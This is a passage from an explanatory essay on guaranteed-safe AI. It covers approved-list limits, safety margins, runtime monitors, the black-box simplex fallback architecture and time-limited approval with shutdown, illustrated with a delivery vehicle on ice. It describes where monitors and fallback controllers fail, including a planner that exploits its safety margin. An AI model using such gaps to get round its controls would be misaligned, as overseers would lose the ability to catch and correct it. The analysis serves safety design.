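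Some safety limits also need very little prediction. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests in another comment that a DNA synthesis machine should make only sequences on an approved list, so it would not have to work out what any sequence does to a human body. The list depends on the judgment of the people who approve it, and someone could still tamper with the machine, but fixing these weaknesses doesn't require simulating a person. A commenter on Dickson's article likewise complains that Dickson attacks a far more ambitious scheme than the narrow checks the researchers had proposed.

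The advantage shrinks when the AI also tries to perform well. A company wants its vehicle to be fast as well as safe, so the planner will look for the fastest plan that passes, which tends to use up whatever margin the limit allows. The robot in the constructed example from As and colleagues exceeded its limit this way. Lowering the limit in the models from 55% to 50% would have prevented this by ruling out the riskier action. A margin like this protects against small errors, but not against a plan that is entirely safe in the models and disastrous in the world.

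### Monitors and fallback controllers

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest supplementing the proof with a monitor that compares what happens with what the world model predicted. If the two disagree, a simple, trustworthy backup takes over. The backup has to suit the situation, since switching off a self-driving car's controller mid-journey would be dangerous. Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps this arrangement for physical systems.

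A proof guarantees a plan's safety only if the world model is right, and a monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitors but is therefore mistaken to argue that they would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee.

Ammann describes one version in detail, the black-box simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody understands, and a cautious baseline controller. The advanced controller does not have to be safe forever, because before each move the system checks whether the baseline controller could still restore safety after two more steps. The advanced controller continues if this check passes; otherwise the baseline controller takes over while recovery is still possible.

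The checks cover only a short period, which helps with the rule above because model errors weaken a 10-step proof much less than a 1,000-step one. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes the check again.

Robotics suggests that a monitor can prevent damage only if a disagreement appears early enough to act on. When the bicycle's rear wheel hit the stairs, the damage itself may have been the first clear sign that the simulator was wrong. Applying this limit to more powerful systems is an inference.

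The system also needs a model to decide whether the baseline controller can still recover. Suppose the delivery vehicle's model sets friction at 0.3 or higher, so the advanced controller is allowed to drive until the vehicle is about 17 metres from an obstacle. If the road is icy and friction is 0.1, the vehicle needs 51 metres to stop. The monitor will detect the error as soon as the brakes come on, because the vehicle will slow at only about 1 m/s² when the model predicted at least 2.9 m/s². By then the baseline controller can only keep braking, and the vehicle will hit the obstacle. For the fallback to be useful, the vehicle would have to brake lightly every so often to test the road, and slow down as soon as it detected ice.
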